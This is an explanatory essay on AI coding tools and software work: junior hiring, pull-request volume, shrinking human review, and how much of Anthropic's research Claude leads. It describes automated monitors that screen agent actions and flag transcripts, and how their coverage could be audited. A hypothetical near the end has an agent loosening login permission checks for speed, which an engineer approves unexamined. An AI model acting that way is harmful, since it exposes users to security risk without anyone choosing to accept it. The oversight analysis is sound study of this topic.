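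Most of the drop was in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. At firms that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Hiring of experienced software engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers did not clearly change. Firms did not lose more technical staff than before, but they became choosier about experienced recruits, who had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree.

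A general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation, because firms did not hire fewer accountants after a review, and reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. But Copilot explains only part of the slump in technology jobs. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the launch, and by 2024 it was 29 percent lower at these firms than in 2022. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10 to 51 percent of that decline to Copilot, depending on how many adopters responded as strongly as the firms in their estimate.

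For most of the study period, Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents that write whole code changes spread later, and they could have a larger effect or reach more senior jobs.

### The same title for different work

New titles have appeared on a small scale, such as "agent systems engineer" in Rawat's job advertisements. Most programmers seem to have kept their titles while their work changed. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and concluded that AI was "radically changing the nature of work" for software developers.

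Someone who wrote code by hand in 2022 and directs AI agents in 2026 could put "software engineer" on a census form both times. Researchers could detect the change from an answer about duties, such as "check code written by AI", but only if they looked for new duties under old titles.

Some work has also moved between titles. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where managers submitted about 86 percent more pull requests after they started using AI, while engineers submitted 27 to 42 percent more, depending on seniority. The managers probably started from a low base, but they were doing more programming, and no official count would class them as programmers.

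### More code, and how much of it people use

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

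AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

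Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of their extra code reached users. With autocomplete, developers recorded 40 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). The total gain was 140 percent when they also used interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

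They explain the gap by human bottlenecks in producing software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard economic formula, with invented equal weights for AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, this gives

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it to no more than 1.26 unless people also did more. The actual ceiling depends on the weights.

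The gap between commits and releases is weak evidence that code review in particular limits releases. The scarce human effort could also be deciding what to build, testing it or finding customers. Flat app use suggests that demand is a limit too, since people have only so much time for apps.

### Is review a bottleneck or a formality?

At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. The next table combines the growth in pull requests with the study's figures on review, scaled to 100 pull requests at the start.

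| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so total human review did not fall. But nine times as many changes had no human review, and approvals without comment nearly tripled. The share of changes that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Review seems to have been a bottleneck, and the company relieved it by letting more changes through with little or no human attention.

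A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. A one-line correction may need no discussion, and half of all changes were approved without comment even before the target. To tell whether review has become a formality, we would want to know how long reviewers spend on each change, how often they reject one, and how many faults they catch.

The evidence on time suggests that human review of AI-written changes is more than a formality. These changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 percent more human comments. However, a change can wait two days for a two-minute look, so the minutes a reviewer spends reading it would be more informative.

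Rejections are harder to interpret. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. Reviewers may have become stricter, but authors can also abandon their own changes, and AI-written changes were about as likely to be merged as comparable ones. As with override rates, a rejection rate means little unless we know how many changes deserved rejection.

Code quality showed no sign of a sudden fall. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

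Planting faults would be a better test, and is easier with software than with insurance claims. A company could remove a permission check from a working change, submit the change for review, and withdraw it before it reached users. If human reviewers caught fewer of these faults each year, their review would be becoming a formality, even if it took just as long. The company should test its automated reviewer separately, because a good one could keep the code safe while people lost the ability to review code themselves.

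*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detectable AI involvement, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

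The rate was much lower, at under 30 percent, for people who run fleets of AI agents. It was already only about 50 percent for this group in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and which projects they work on. But the further fall is what one would expect if they were producing more code than their colleagues could read.

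### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

At AI companies, some of the code is used to build the next AI system, so losing control of it could have wider consequences. According to "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The 90 percent figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

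Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring control. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic used a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. "Led" appears to mean AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of it.

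To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

Using Claude to rate its own contribution is an obvious weakness, though it's unclear whether any error would make the ratings too high or too low. Written records could make Claude's share look too large if researchers chose an experiment in conversation and only their instructions to Claude were saved. Anthropic could check this by asking the researchers who did a random sample of the tasks to rate Claude's contribution without seeing Claude's ratings.

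The jump from under 1 to 26 percent may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a quarter of the work to that level. The share could rise just as quickly again if many of the remaining tasks are now close to AL4.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provides an outside check on AI's contribution in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, probably mostly because AI is doing AI research. This supports the idea that Claude does a large part of the work, but it doesn't show who directs that work. Anthropic also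 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If people supervise only a quarter of the work, how well they supervise it becomes very important. An automated system checks what Anthropic's agents are about to do, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, according to IT之家. That could be enough if the software reliably ranks the worst cases highest. To check this, Anthropic's staff could also read 50 random transcripts a week from those the software ranked lower.

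### Directing the work or approving it

One interpretation is that programmers have moved into a more senior role, deciding what to build while AI writes the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so expertise still seems to matter.

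Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division in research. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. At Anthropic, a new employee might be told to fix a broken export button and a more experienced one to find out why a network is slow, while the most senior people decide what the team should build next. If AI takes over tasks like fixing the button, the people who remain will spend more of their time deciding what to build. This fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms kept hiring experienced engineers but cut back on juniors.

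The other interpretation is that people are being reduced to approving work they barely examine. The fall in human review at He and colleagues' company supports this, as do the low review rates among people who run fleets of agents. People may not keep the planning decisions for long either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. And if firms hire fewer juniors, fewer people will gain the experience needed to direct the work well.

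The evidence that people direct the work is strongest at the start of a task, while the evidence that they merely approve it is strongest at the end, and both could be true of the same programmer. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a company's login page faster. The agent makes it check each user's permissions once a day instead of at every login, so dismissed employees can still log in for hours. The engineer sees that the page is faster and approves the change, so she has chosen the goal without anyone deciding to accept the security risk.

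A company could find out how common this is by picking merged changes at random and asking whoever approved them what each one does, what could go wrong and how to undo it. If engineers can usually answer, they are still directing the work in a meaningful sense, even if they no longer write any code.
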